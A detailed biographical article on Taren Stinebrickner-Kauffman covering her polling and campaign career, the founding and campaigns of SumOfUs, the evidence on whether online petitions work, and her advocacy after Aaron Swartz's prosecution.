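# Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, founder of SumOfUs and chief executive of the Golden Gate Institute for AI

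## Education and first campaign jobs, to 2010

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman is an Australian-American campaigner who founded SumOfUs, an online group that presses companies on labour, environmental and human rights issues. She now heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a San Francisco think tank. She came to AI after most of two decades in elections and online campaigning, already knowing how to get large numbers of people to act.

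### Education and polling

She graduated in mathematics from Duke University with highest honours in 2004. The best early source is DePauw University's notice of a talk she gave in Indiana, *Crain Lecture Series Welcomes Pollster Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, November 28* (2006). She also studied political science and English at Duke, according to me.sh's *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, an online profile probably based on her own CV.

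As an undergraduate, she studied how counting prisoners affected electoral districts. The US census counted them as residents of the place where they were imprisoned, and states used those counts to draw districts of equal population, though almost none let prisoners vote. If a district of 100,000 people included 5,000 prisoners, the other 95,000 would elect as many legislators as the 100,000 people in a district without a prison, giving each of them about 5 per cent more weight. According to DePauw University's summary, Stinebrickner-Kauffman found that the practice noticeably diluted votes in urban, minority and Democratic areas and helped rural white Republicans. The *Virginia Journal of Social Policy and the Law* published her findings in an article of about 30,000 words, and she argued the case in newspapers, including the *Christian Science Monitor*.

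Online biographies also connect her with the second year of a summer research programme for undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Center for Intelligent Information Retrieval, a laboratory that studies the science behind search engines, hosted the programme. Its *CIIR Timeline* dates the second year to June 2000, shortly before she would have started at Duke. Her project there is unknown. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the programme took ten students a year, and their projects included matching images, searching handwritten documents and building visual interfaces in Java.

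Her first known campaign job was as deputy field director for Lois Murphy, a Democrat who ran for Congress in 2004. She then became an analyst at the Mellman Group, a polling firm, and still held that post when she spoke at DePauw in November 2006. She did survey and qualitative research for Democrats in close races, from state legislatures to governorships, and for national campaigns on the environment and education. *A 'Prince of Polling'* (Bernstein, 2016) describes how the firm's founder, Mark Mellman, defends polls and focus groups against the complaint that they make politicians timid. In 2007 she went to work for an online campaigning group. Such groups use small random samples of their email lists to infer what the whole list thinks, much as pollsters do with an electorate.

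### How an online campaigning group works

An online campaigning group asks people on a large email list to sign petitions, give money and protest. The model began with MoveOn, which a married couple started in 1998 as an email group for people who wanted Congress to censure President Clinton rather than impeach him, according to Brookings' *Online Campaigning Part 1*. Jeremy Heimans and David Madden, two Australians who met at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, adapted the model as GetUp in 2005, after Australia's conservative government won control of the Senate. Barry (2007) reported in *Getup, stand up*, a blog post from that year's election campaign, that GetUp claimed 17,000 members in its first week and over 200,000 after two years. GetUp helped found Avaaz, which took the model worldwide in 2007 under Ricken Patel. Avaaz had more than 30 million members by the time the Carnegie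 Council (2013) interviewed Patel.

These groups usually count as a "member" anyone on their email list who has taken an action, even just signing one petition. Trade union members, by contrast, pay dues and can usually vote for the leadership. The groups' membership totals therefore measure how many people they can write to, which is well above the number who will act on the next email.

Groups build their email lists through petitions. Signers leave a name and an email address, and the group can then write to them about other causes. Groups can also buy addresses. Brookings cites a client of Care2, a for-profit petition site, that paid $42,800 for the details of 19,935 people, or about $2.15 each. One in ten became a donor. Together they gave $54,461 in the first year and $94,835 over two years, more than twice what the client had paid. Care2 used the case in a marketing presentation, so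 it had an incentive to choose a favorable one.

Before a group emails its whole list, its staff normally test the message on a small part of it. In a hypothetical example, a group with 200,000 addresses has two drafts of an email about the same petition. It sends each draft to a separate random sample of 10,000 people. A few hours later, draft A has 300 signatures (3.0 per cent) and draft B has 390 (3.9 per cent).

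If the drafts were equally good, the difference in signing rate between two such samples would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), or about 0.26 percentage points, where p is the overall signing rate, here 3.45 per cent, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. The gap of 0.9 points is about three and a half times as large, and chance would produce one that big less than once in a thousand tries. So the group sends B to the remaining 180,000 people and can expect about 7,000 signatures, where A would have brought 5,400. With samples of only 1,000, the same percentages would have meant 30 signatures against 39, a gap that chance alone would produce more than a quarter of the time. A large list is therefore worth more than its size suggests, because it has enough people for tests like this one.

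The staff also have to decide what to count. If the people who signed A later gave $600 and those who signed B gave $400, a group short of money might prefer A, though a few gifts on each side would be weak evidence. When neither draft gets much response, the easiest course is to drop the subject, so the preferences of people on the list shape what the group works on.

Some groups ask their members which campaigns to run. Brett Solomon, who ran GetUp in 2007 and later spoke for Avaaz's way of working in NonProfit PRO's *Giving Voice*, argued that an organisation should consult its members rather than choose its campaigns "behind closed doors". Hanson, in *The organized millions online*, was less sure that power lies with the members, because the people who run these sites decide which campaigns get prominence and staff time, and nobody outside elected them. He also thought the groups lacked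 policy expertise and were too quick to launch campaigns in response to a crisis, and he warned that three hundred very vocal people with a clever campaign could win a change the majority would not support. Consulting members answers only part of this, since they choose among the options put to them and the wider public that has to live with the result is not consulted.

A signature is most useful when it leads to something harder. Campaigners ask people who have signed to donate, then perhaps to ring a politician or turn up somewhere, and most people drop out at each step. One GetUp appeal in 2007 raised over $250,000 in 72 hours in gifts averaging $50, according to the Centre for Policy Development's *GettingUp and at ’em*. That is roughly 5,000 gifts from a list of 200,000. In FairSay's *Activism around an election*, Oliver MacColl, the group's national organiser, counted 8,000 volunteers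 over the whole election period, or about 4 per cent of the list if all of them were on it. These fractions are small, but few Australian organisations could have found so many people so fast. GetUp later persuaded members who owned shares in a company to use their rights as shareholders to force an extraordinary general meeting. Stinebrickner-Kauffman would make much use of shareholders' rights at SumOfUs.

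American groups of this kind often register under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, the status for "social welfare" nonprofits. SumOfUs did so, according to its *Our board*. A 501(c)(4) pays no tax on donations and may lobby without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Donors to 501(c)(3) charities can, but the law limits how much those charities may lobby. A group that relies on many small gifts loses little by giving up the deduction, since few people who send $20 would claim it.

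### GetUp and the AFL-CIO, 2007 to 2008

Two Australian reports from 2007 confirm that she was GetUp's electoral director, and both call her Taren Stinebrickner. Her most visible work there was on voter enrolment. Parliament had changed the law so that the electoral rolls closed at 8pm on the day the government called the election. Previously people had another week to enrol, and 80,000 new voters had enrolled in that week before the last election. The Australian news site Crikey reported that a poll for GetUp found 82 per cent of people did not know about the change.

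GetUp sent volunteers to sign people up to vote, chiefly in marginal seats. At its stations in seven such seats over one weekend, 925 people said they were not enrolled or were enrolled at the wrong address, 400 of them in the Sydney seat of Wentworth. Stinebrickner-Kauffman told Crikey that "Wentworth may well be decided by fewer than 400 votes." That comparison is loose, because 400 missing voters would change the margin by 400 only if they all backed the same candidate. Volunteers who set out to find unenrolled people will also find more of them than a random sample would.

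It is hard to tell how many people the drive enrolled, partly because some of the figures count forms handed out, which may not all have led to enrolments. GetUp told Crikey that it expected to enrol around 5,000 people by the end of the week. MacColl later wrote that nearly 4,000 forms were handed out during the enrolment week. In mid-October, Barry reported Stinebrickner-Kauffman's own figure of 5,000 cards handed out since August, with 300 people signed up on campuses in the latest week.

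In the wider election programme, paid organisers worked in the most important areas, interns from the national office covered the next tier, and volunteers elsewhere could use online tools to organise themselves. By MacColl's count, 3,500 people in more than 100 electorates handed out cards on polling day comparing the parties' policies. GetUp also ran a website, used by about 150,000 people, that matched voters with candidates by their answers to a questionnaire. Only a handful of candidates from the governing Coalition answered it, so most users could not be matched with a Liberal. The electoral commission received several complaints about the site, and a Liberal senator, Eric Abetz, raised the matter in parliament. iTnews' *GetUp! accuses Liberal Party of smear campaign* reported that GetUp accused him of a smear campaign.

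GetUp's claim to be independent was already in dispute. It said that it backed no party, and its first board included a former Liberal leader, John Hewson, who left within a month, as well as two Labor figures, Bill Shorten and Evan Thornley. Liberals called its emails spam, while from the far left, WSWS's *GetUp! Action for Australia* (2007) described its work as protest politics in support of Labor. Solomon replied, fairly, that the group drew progressive members because it stood for social justice, economic fairness and the environment. GetUp took a side in politics but had no formal tie to a party.

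By the spring of 2008 Stinebrickner-Kauffman was senior political strategist at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. She gave that title in an article she wrote for Crikey about the federation's campaign against John McCain, the Republican candidate for president. The article must date from between 12 March, when the federation launched its website on McCain, and 17 May, the date of a door-knocking day she described as upcoming. She put the federation's election budget at $54 million; the Los Angeles Times' *AFL-CIO takes aim at John McCain* (2008) gave $53 million. She argued that the unions could not wait for the Democrats to choose between Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, because McCain's image as a maverick would take months to undo. She also wrote that Australia's unions had largely adapted their 2007 election strategy from the AFL-CIO's.

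She promised what might be "the most sophisticated polling and targeting operation in history". *Winning Over Labor*, a contractor's account in Campaigns & Elections, credits that operation with much of a 12-point rise, from 50 per cent, in Obama's support among union members in one state. However, the contractor was one of the federation's direct mail firms, and the rise also reflects everything else that moved voters that year. Her role in the programme is not on record.

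### Climate campaigns, 2009 to 2010

She next worked at Avaaz. Short biographies from later in her career, including those from Personal Democracy Forum and in *Building 21st Century Movements*, confirm this, but only me.sh gives her title, senior climate campaigner. Avaaz's emails help date her time there. "Taren" is one of 24 first names at the foot of *The Global Climate Wake-Up Call*, from the autumn of 2009, and appears again under *How to keep us all safe*, sent during the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen that December.

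The September campaign tried to get online supporters to protest in person. Avaaz, which by then had 3.6 million members, told them afterwards that in a few days they could "flood the streets and crash phone lines from Mexico City to Mumbai". In London, about 300 people gathered in Parliament Square, chanted "tick" to suggest a clock running down, and on a signal rang the government from their mobile phones. One of them reached the prime minister, Gordon Brown, and told him she was deeply concerned about the negotiations, as reported in Left Foot Forward's *Climate activist tells Brown of “deep concern” over Copenhagen* (2009). The campaign's design was largely responsible for this, since a crowd of that size would not normally get to speak to a prime minister. HuffPost's *Slacktivism Strikes Back* suggested that the real power of such groups might lie with supporters at home, who could press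 their own governments while the talks went on.

Avaaz counted thousands of vigils and rallies and millions of signatures for a fair, ambitious and binding treaty, but the governments at the Copenhagen summit did not agree on one. The group conceded in a piece titled *Copenhagen* that "this summit didn't change the world."

Stinebrickner-Kauffman then joined the Alliance for Climate Protection, an American advocacy group founded by Al Gore. Bridge Partners' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, a recruiter's notice, confirms the employer. The dates, January to August 2010, come from Zonebourse's *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, a financial data page that lists her as a director or board member. That listing is probably a garbled version of her title on me.sh, director of analytics and online strategy. According to the me.sh profile, she also managed a "call tool" for the Democratic National Committee,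 presumably software for volunteers who telephone voters. The profile lists this job between the Alliance and SumOfUs, which would put it around the midterm elections of November 2010.

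## SumOfUs, 2011 to 2016

Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded SumOfUs in 2011 to press companies much as MoveOn and GetUp pressed governments. In a farewell letter to members that Pressenza published, she recalled starting with "little more than a laptop and an idea". The idea was that corporations had too much power over people's lives and that ordinary people should stand up to them. In one of its first campaigns, the group asked Google to leave the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

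### Money and legal form

SumOfUs received seed money from New Media Ventures, a nonprofit that backs young progressive media and technology projects and that Stinebrickner-Kauffman later ran. SumOfUs' 501(c)(4) status let it lobby and work with trade unions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It took no money from companies or governments.

Mashable reported in November 2015 that about 85 per cent of SumOfUs' funds came from small donations by members. The group's *Our Funding* reports 286,484 gifts in 2016, averaging $14, or about $4 million in all. The group's tax filing for that year also shows $631,515 from one anonymous person, and foundations such as Open Society gave grants.

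SumOfUs relied on $14 gifts, so it could survive the loss of almost any donor, but it had to keep asking for money, and people give more readily to a group that wins. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's accounts of what the campaigns achieved were therefore written partly to raise money. Her farewell letter lists the group's "greatest hits" and asks for money four times.

### How it ran campaigns

The Washington Post reported in January 2014 that SumOfUs had borrowed the "minimum viable product" from software start-ups. A start-up using this method releases the most basic version it can test and invests more only if people respond. In online campaigning, that version is usually a petition page and an email to part of the group's mailing list. If few people sign, the group has lost a little staff time. If many sign, it can pay for advertisements, a protest or a trip to the company's annual meeting. The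 trial shows whether members care about an issue, but not whether the company will give way.

*Sum of Us*, a 2014 profile in Huck magazine, described 24 campaigners working from homes and coffee shops around the world, with no permanent office. They often used their email list to support groups that knew more about a subject. They helped fund a legal case that the Hupacasath First Nation brought in Canada, and with Earthworks, an American environmental group, they ran a petition against a planned mine at Bristol Bay in Alaska. Huck credited SumOfUs with convincing the mining company Rio Tinto to abandon the Alaskan project. Angus Wong, the campaigner Huck interviewed, said more cautiously that the timing of the decision "made us believe" that the petition had made a difference.

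SumOfUs also worked across borders, because a multinational's factories, customers and shareholders are often in different countries. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,000 people, members took letters to Gap store managers. They also paid for Bangladeshi trade unionists to travel to the United States and try to meet Walmart's executives. Big clothing brands then signed a safety accord, which Stinebrickner-Kauffman credited to the protests in her letter. But Gap and Walmart refused to sign it and set up a rival scheme.

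SumOfUs combined petitions with shareholder activism. In the United States, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could then propose a resolution at its annual meeting. Most such resolutions are advisory and most lose, but the directors have to respond in front of investors and reporters. SumOfUs took its protest against neonicotinoids, a class of pesticides that harm bees, to the annual meeting of Bayer, their German manufacturer.

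### Counting the members

The Washington Post put the membership at 2.5 million in January 2014. That August, Huck congratulated the group on reaching five million. The profile, first printed earlier that year, gave four million as the combined membership of the groups in SumOfUs's coalitions. On StackShare, a website about the software that companies use, SumOfUs said it had over 5 million members three years after its launch. In 2016 Stinebrickner-Kauffman wrote that more than 10 million people had taken action.

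These figures can all be right. In her 2017 slides *Growth 101*, Stinebrickner-Kauffman attributed the first jump, in early 2012, to a viral petition about Starbucks, probably the one thanking the company for supporting same-sex marriage. A year and a half of steady growth followed, and then a "growth surge". That would put the surge in late 2013 or soon after, so the list could well have doubled between January and August 2014.

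The slides also show how such a surge can happen. Suppose each person who signs a petition brings in k others on average. If k is below 1, then 10,000 initial signers lead to 10,000/(1 − k) in total, which is 20,000 when k is 0.5 and 100,000 when k is 0.9. A small increase in how readily people share a petition can therefore add many signers. A group can also pay for new members, as Care2's client did, and keep doing so as long as each one brings in more in donations than they cost to recruit.

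But she was wary of the membership total. She defined a "vanity metric" as a number that feels good but doesn't help with decisions. One of the signs she listed was that it always goes up, and the number of people who have ever taken action can only go up. In about its third year, SumOfUs switched its main internal measure from email subscribers to "Members Returning for Action", the number of people in a month who take an action that is not their first. Someone who signs one petition and never returns stays in the membership total but is never counted in the newer measure. Teams launching in new languages still used subscribers as their main measure at first, as the English-language team had.

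### The Apple campaign, 2012

In January 2012 the American radio programme This American Life broadcast Mike Daisey's account of visiting a Chinese factory run by Foxconn, Apple's largest supplier. In the middle of that month Apple published its yearly report on its suppliers, named them for the first time and said it was joining the Fair Labor Association, a factory inspection body funded partly by businesses. Apple had issued such reports since 2007 and had probably been preparing this one for some time, though Godelnik, in *Occupy Wall Street Goes Virtual, Targeting Apple through Petitions*, took Apple's actions as a quick response to the broadcast.

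On 25 January the New York Times published a long report on the harm to workers involved in making the iPad. Every year since 2007, more than half of the suppliers Apple audited had broken some part of its code of conduct. One Apple executive told the paper that customers cared more about a new iPhone than about working conditions in China.

Two petitions challenged that executive's view. Mark Shields, a consultant in Washington and a devoted Apple customer, started one on Change.org after hearing the radio programme. He asked for a plan to protect workers during product launches, when he said pressure to meet quotas caused more injuries and suicides. In the other, SumOfUs asked Apple to overhaul how its suppliers treated workers in time for the iPhone 5, due later that year. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Petition calls for “ethical” iPhone 5*, the group wanted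 independent audits and American standards of protection, even if Apple's profits fell or its prices rose. Stinebrickner-Kauffman told the Daily News that Apple's brand appealed to ethical consumers and that the company needed "to live up to that brand". Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that any suggestion the company didn't care was "patently false and offensive".

By Godelnik's count, the Change.org petition soon had more than 160,000 signatures and the SumOfUs petition had 47,000, less than a quarter of the total. On 9 February campaigners delivered about 250,000 signatures from the two petitions to Apple stores in Washington, New York, San Francisco, London, Sydney and Bangalore. ABC News reported in *Apple Targeted in DC Rally Over Ethical Manufacturing* that Shields handed three boxes to polite clerks in Georgetown, who promised to pass his details to their superiors.

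A few days later Apple gave more details of the association's inspections. Stinebrickner-Kauffman pointed out in a press release that the news "came just a few days after" the delivery. Change.org went further, saying its campaign had prompted Apple to ask for the investigation. AppleInsider objected in *'Slacktivism' groups claim credit for Apple supplier audits after the fact* that Apple had announced its plans with the association a month earlier. It also found her release contradictory for taking credit for the pressure on Apple while dismissing the result as an attempt to "whitewash" the problem using a "corporate mouthpiece".

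AppleInsider was right that Apple joined the association before it received the petitions, so the petitions can't have caused it to join. They may have affected what followed, such as how soon the inspections began or how much Apple was willing to promise. But Apple was also under pressure from the New York Times, the radio programme and labour groups in China at the time, and separating the petitions' effect from theirs would take evidence from inside the company. The contradiction is less serious, since a company under pressure may well respond with a gesture, though if Apple did so here, the campaign had won very little.

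The evidence behind the larger petition was also weaker than its signers knew. In March This American Life retracted Daisey's episode after finding that he had invented parts of it. At the end of the month, however, the inspectors reported serious abuses at three Foxconn factories, where nearly 300,000 workers made Apple products. They found that employees often worked more than 60 hours a week. Chinese law allows 36 hours of overtime a month, or a total of about 49 hours a week. Foxconn also paid some workers for overtime only in half-hour blocks, so those workers earned nothing for 29 extra minutes.

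Apple and Foxconn promised to bring working hours within legal limits by July 2013 and to protect workers' pay as their hours fell. They also promised back pay for unpaid overtime. In August the association reported steady progress and said that every reform due by then was complete.

*Polishing Apple*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with trade union funding, found this verdict far too favourable. It showed that the association had counted token changes as finished reforms. At one factory, the association gave full credit for raising the number of workers on a 32-person union committee from two to "at least three", which meant managers could hold the other 29 seats. Foxconn had cut the unpaid block of overtime from 30 minutes to 15, but someone who regularly stayed 25 minutes late would still lose about 50 hours' pay a year. Workers never received the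 back pay. The association said that Foxconn had kept no records of the time they spent in unpaid meetings, and the institute replied that this was Foxconn's own fault.

The institute also cited Hong Kong researchers who found up to 100 hours of overtime a month on some iPhone lines at Zhengzhou that September. Zhengzhou was not one of the three inspected factories, so this doesn't directly refute the inspectors, but it is evidence against the association's statements that Foxconn was making the reforms at all its Chinese plants. The institute acknowledged that hours had fallen and overtime pay had improved at some sites.

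Stinebrickner-Kauffman's warning about the association is therefore better supported than any claim to have influenced Apple. SumOfUs later set up a website showing an iPhone whose battery would run out a year after Apple's March promises. GoodElectronics, a network concerned with conditions in the electronics industry, published SumOfUs's own assessment that little had changed in workers' daily lives.

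### Palm oil and coal

SumOfUs petitioned Kellogg to "get tough" with Wilmar, a palm oil company that was its partner in a joint venture, or to end the venture. Growers often clear rainforest to plant oil palms. In February 2014 Kellogg promised to buy only sustainable palm oil. Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network had also campaigned on palm oil, and Wilmar had adopted its own policy against deforestation two months earlier. SumOfUs was part of a coalition that won, but how much it contributed is unknown.

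Its campaign against PepsiCo had a more mixed result. Small donations paid for a parody video that drew more than 20 million views, by Stinebrickner-Kauffman's count. PepsiCo issued a new policy, but she told members it had a "huge loophole" because it left out the company's producer in Indonesia.

In 2015 the bank Standard Chartered stopped helping the Indian company Adani to finance a giant coal mine in Queensland. SumOfUs had pressed the bank to withdraw, as had Greenpeace and other environmental groups, but low coal prices had also made the mine a poor risk. Adani later built a smaller version with its own money. The campaign may have helped to delay and shrink the mine.

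### Whether petitions work

Most petitions fail. Brookings' *Online Campaigning Part 3* cites an analysis of 19,789 petitions on a British government site between 2011 and 2013. Half had a single signature, 5 per cent had more than 500, and 0.7 per cent reached the 10,000 needed for an official reply. Pew Research Center's *We the People* (2016) examined all 4,799 public petitions on the White House's site and found only one that was instrumental in a significant law, which let people unlock their mobile phones. Even petitions with millions of signatures can fail. Mele's *Online Petitions Take Citizen Participation to New Levels* (2016) describes one with 4.9 million that asked the Electoral College to choose Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump.

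These failure rates don't carry over directly to SumOfUs. Anyone could start a petition on the government sites, whereas SumOfUs chose its targets and dropped ideas that did badly in trials. It also mainly targeted companies. The political scientist David Karpf argues that companies have become more responsive to public pressure than the American government, because they spend heavily on their brands and want customers in big cities. By that argument, Apple would be a better target than a senator with a safe seat.

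Who signs a petition also matters more than how many people sign. In Western Australia, a parent named Travis Beasley used a petition with only 399 signatures to save three trees beside a school, according to Brookings. He recognised most of the names, the education minister got an email each time someone signed, and the local member of parliament took up the case. A company that receives 250,000 names from around the world can't easily tell how many of those people would stop buying its products, and Shields would not say whether he would give up his.

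Even a petition that fails adds names to the email list. Karpf points out that MoveOn's original petition failed to persuade Congress but still led to a large organisation. The Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, whom Huck quoted as a sceptic, thought that "real activism" also meant going in person to make demands, with the risk that involves. SumOfUs did some of this at shops and shareholder meetings, though only a tiny fraction of the people on its list could take part.

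Stinebrickner-Kauffman knew how weak the evidence was, and gave campaigners a 13-minute talk telling them they knew nothing about their organisations' impact. SumOfUs was also the client for *Impact evaluation for digital campaigning*, a student project at New York University's Wagner school that drew on interviews with more than 25 campaigning organisations, political parties and others. It recommended ways for SumOfUs to monitor and evaluate its work. Stinebrickner-Kauffman deserves credit for raising a question that might embarrass campaigning groups, since few of them would pay it much attention. The same doubt about impact applies to her press release about Apple and to the victories in her farewell letter.

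### Critics on the right and left

InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, cites two critics of SumOfUs. In a 2015 column in Canada's Financial Post, Vivian Krause called the group "the same old tar sands campaigner" and, according to InfluenceWatch, accused it of using unscientific methods against the oil and gas industry. David Zaruk, a former specialist in risk and science communication in the European Union, made a similar complaint in 2018 about its campaign against pesticides in Germany.

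European regulators relicensed the weedkiller glyphosate for five years in 2017, against SumOfUs's wishes, but in 2018 they banned certain pesticides that the group had campaigned against to protect bees. SumOfUs was therefore not simply at odds with the science. The complaint that it played down uncertainty is harder to answer, because a group that tests its messages by how many people sign has little reason to dwell on uncertainty.

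The anti-capitalist blog Wrong Kind of Green objected in March 2012 that SumOfUs propped up capitalism by encouraging companies to behave better instead of trying to bring them down. This description is largely fair. SumOfUs asked Apple for an iPhone that customers could buy with a clear conscience, and it thanked Starbucks in a petition. But this approach was a fault only if someone had a more promising way to help Foxconn's workers in 2012, and a campaign to abolish Apple was very unlikely to shorten their hours.

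### Technology and organising

At Progress 2015, an Australian conference for campaigners, Stinebrickner-Kauffman argued that technology drives social change and was now changing how it happens. Her main example was the 1965 march at Selma, Alabama, where police attacked civil rights marchers. Such violence was not new, but Americans across the country now saw it on television. People came to join further marches, and President Johnson had to act. She thought phone cameras were having the same effect for Black Lives Matter, since most Americans now carried one and could film the police. She also cited the abolition of the slave trade, the youth climate movement and SumOfUs.

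The examples show that technology can make a protest far more powerful, but not that it drives change. The cameras at Selma had something to film because people had organised a march and were willing to be beaten. Technology can also undermine a tactic. Karpf suspects that online petitions faded partly because Facebook began to promote video, although he says he has no hard data to test this. When a video goes viral, the platform has the list of viewers and the campaigners don't, which was a serious loss for a group that had grown by collecting email addresses.

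Stinebrickner-Kauffman left SumOfUs in 2016. In her farewell letter, she told members that it was time for her "to take on different challenges" and asked them to help stop Bayer's planned merger with the American agrochemical company Monsanto, which European regulators approved in 2018. Hannah Lownsbrough became executive director in November 2016. SumOfUs changed its name to Ekō in 2023.

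## Law reform, Change.org and New Media Ventures, 2013 to 2022

While still running SumOfUs, Stinebrickner-Kauffman began campaigning on computer crime law and access to research. Her partner, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, died in January 2013 while facing federal charges for downloading academic articles. Within a week she appeared on the news programme Democracy Now! and asked Congress to change the law that prosecutors had used against him.

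### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. Other parts cover fraud and damage. Obtaining information is by itself a misdemeanour, but is a felony if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000.

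The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the Act never explains what "without authorization" means. Some prosecutors took it to include breaking a website's terms of service. *Summary of Aaron's Law*, from Senator Wyden's office, says that under this reading people could go to prison for lying about their age on Facebook.

Swartz had used the network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to copy articles from JSTOR, a nonprofit digital library of scholarly journals. The fullest account is MIT's own review, *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013). In one night in September 2010, Swartz downloaded more than 450,000 articles and overloaded a JSTOR server. JSTOR and MIT blocked his computer, but he changed its network address and continued. In October, JSTOR cut off the whole campus for three days. Swartz made over 4.3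 million more downloads between late November and his arrest in January 2011. By then he had left a laptop under a cardboard box in a basement network closet.

### The argument over the prosecution

In July 2011 prosecutors charged Swartz with wire fraud and three offences under the Act, alleging that he meant to put the articles on file-sharing sites. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Hacker Charged with Stealing Over Four Million Documents from MIT Network* (2011). Carmen Ortiz, the US Attorney for Massachusetts, said that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar". Her office later increased the charges from four to thirteen.

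In the Democracy Now! interview, republished by Havana Times as *Aaron Swartz's Partner, Expert Witness Say Prosecutors Unfairly Targeted Dead Activist*, Stinebrickner-Kauffman replied that Swartz had the right to read each of the articles and had merely taken a lot of them, which she called "mildly inconsiderate behavior". Alex Stamos, a security consultant who was due to testify for the defence, pointed out that MIT let visitors onto its network and let them use JSTOR without identifying themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that Swartz broke in at the start, but a weaker defence of the later downloads, because by then he knew that JSTOR and MIT were trying to keep him out.

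Orin Kerr, a law professor who had long wanted to narrow the Act, gave the most careful defence of the charges. Listics' *Prosecutorial excess* quotes his conclusion that they rested on "a fair reading of the law". In a second post, on The Volokh Conspiracy (2013), Kerr argued that some punishment was right. Swartz had written a manifesto in 2008 urging people to copy and share journals, and Kerr thought he was trying to make a democratically enacted law unenforceable instead of persuading people to change it. But he also thought the six months in prison that prosecutors had offered might have been too severe, and that the Act turned minor offences into felonies much too easily. He wanted to repeal one section because it largely duplicated the law on wire fraud. Stanford CIS (2013), the university's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that each overlapping charge gives the prosecution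 another chance to win, and that a judge can take related conduct into account after a conviction on just one.

Much of the public dispute was about how long Swartz would have spent in prison. In a statement reproduced in Turley's *The Obama Administration's Inspector Javert Speaks* (2013), Ortiz said that her office would have recommended six months in a low-security setting and had never sought the maximum. In March the attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate that the government had never intended more than about five months. Stinebrickner-Kauffman accused him of misleading the Senate. In a statement printed in Techdirt's *Aaron Swartz's Partner Accuses DOJ Of Lying, Seizing Evidence Without A Warrant*, she wrote that prosecutors were pursuing seven years if the case went to trial.

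Both accounts can be true, because prosecutors offered the short sentence only in return for a guilty plea. Suppose a defendant cares only about his expected time in prison. A 7 per cent chance of seven years comes to about six months, so he should plead guilty unless he is at least 93 per cent sure of acquittal. An innocent person might well plead guilty, which supports her complaint about coercion. Holder called the offer a good use of prosecutors' discretion. Democracy Now!'s *Holder Defends Prosecution of Internet Freedom Activist Aaron Swartz* (2013) reports that John Cornyn, a Republican senator, told him that it looked like an attempt to bully someone over something minor.

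Kerr wrote that prosecutors routinely used such tactics against defendants nobody had heard of, and that people angry about this case should complain about those cases too. Stinebrickner-Kauffman reached a different conclusion from Kerr's, but she had made the same point on television, adding that most defendants had far less money and support than Swartz.

### What she asked for

Nearly 1,000 people attended a public memorial in New York on 19 January, according to Courthouse News. Stinebrickner-Kauffman made five demands in her speech there, which Crooks and Liars (2013) listed. She wanted the US Attorney's office in Massachusetts held to account, and she wanted MIT never again to be "complicit" in such a case. She wanted all academic research, old and new, to be free to everyone. She also wanted Congress to pass and strengthen a bill known as Aaron's Law, and to reform criminal justice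 as a whole. She told the audience that it was deeply shameful to care more about believing you were changing the world than about changing it, a point she later made to other campaigners in her talk about impact.

As well as accusing the prosecutors of severity, she alleged that the lead prosecutor had told the Secret Service to hold evidence without a warrant, misled the judge about it and withheld material that would have helped the defence. emptywheel's *Stephen Heymann Involved in Swartz Investigation before Arrest* describes a similar formal complaint that Swartz's last lawyer had already made to the Justice Department's ethics office. These remained allegations because the case ended before a judge ruled on the disputed evidence.

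She also called the prosecution political. The Justice Department had told congressional staff that prosecutors used Swartz's 2008 manifesto as evidence of his intent. In The Guardian's *Aaron Swartz's partner accuses US of delaying investigation into prosecution* (2013), she objected that his interests had since moved on to health care, climate change and money in politics. In Next TV's *DOJ: Aaron Swartz Prosecution Not Political*, an official denied that politics had motivated the case. The official's position was stronger, because courts commonly use people's writings as evidence of their plans, and a manifesto about copying journals was plainly relevant to a case about copying them. It is less clear how much a five-year-old text could prove, and Stinebrickner-Kauffman said that neither she nor anyone else knew what Swartz had meant to do with the articles.

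Her first demand had little effect. More than 25,000 people signed a White House petition to remove Ortiz, enough to qualify for an official response, but Ortiz kept her post until 2017.

### MIT's report

MIT published its review on 30 July 2013. Abelson and colleagues found that the university had not asked for a prosecution and had decided to stay neutral. It told prosecutors not to assume it wanted Swartz in prison, but did not say it opposed prison. After private talks with the lead prosecutor, MIT officials believed that their opinion would change nothing and that a public statement might make matters worse for Swartz.

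The reviewers criticised MIT's leaders for not looking into the details of the charges until a year after the indictment, and for failing to consider that the Act was "a poorly drafted and questionable criminal law" and that the government was being overtly aggressive. They concluded that MIT's neutrality might have been prudent but took too little account of its traditional leadership on such questions. They ended with eight questions for the university, including what part it should play in reforming the Act and whether it should do more for open access.

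In *Sharing Professor Abelson's report*, MIT's president, Reif (2013), called the university's decisions "reasonable, appropriate and made in good faith". He ordered a review of how MIT kept and handed over electronic records, asked its senior leaders to propose other changes, and arranged for staff and students to discuss the wider questions that autumn.

Stinebrickner-Kauffman called the report a "whitewash". In her statement, reproduced by Price (2013) in the *Boston Globe*, she argued that MIT had not been neutral, because its lawyers gave prosecutors full access to witnesses and evidence but refused the defence the same access. She thought prosecutors would have had no case if MIT had publicly opposed the prosecution. She also wanted MIT to stop objecting to the release of the Secret Service's files on Swartz, which a Wired reporter had requested and a judge had ordered the government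 to release.

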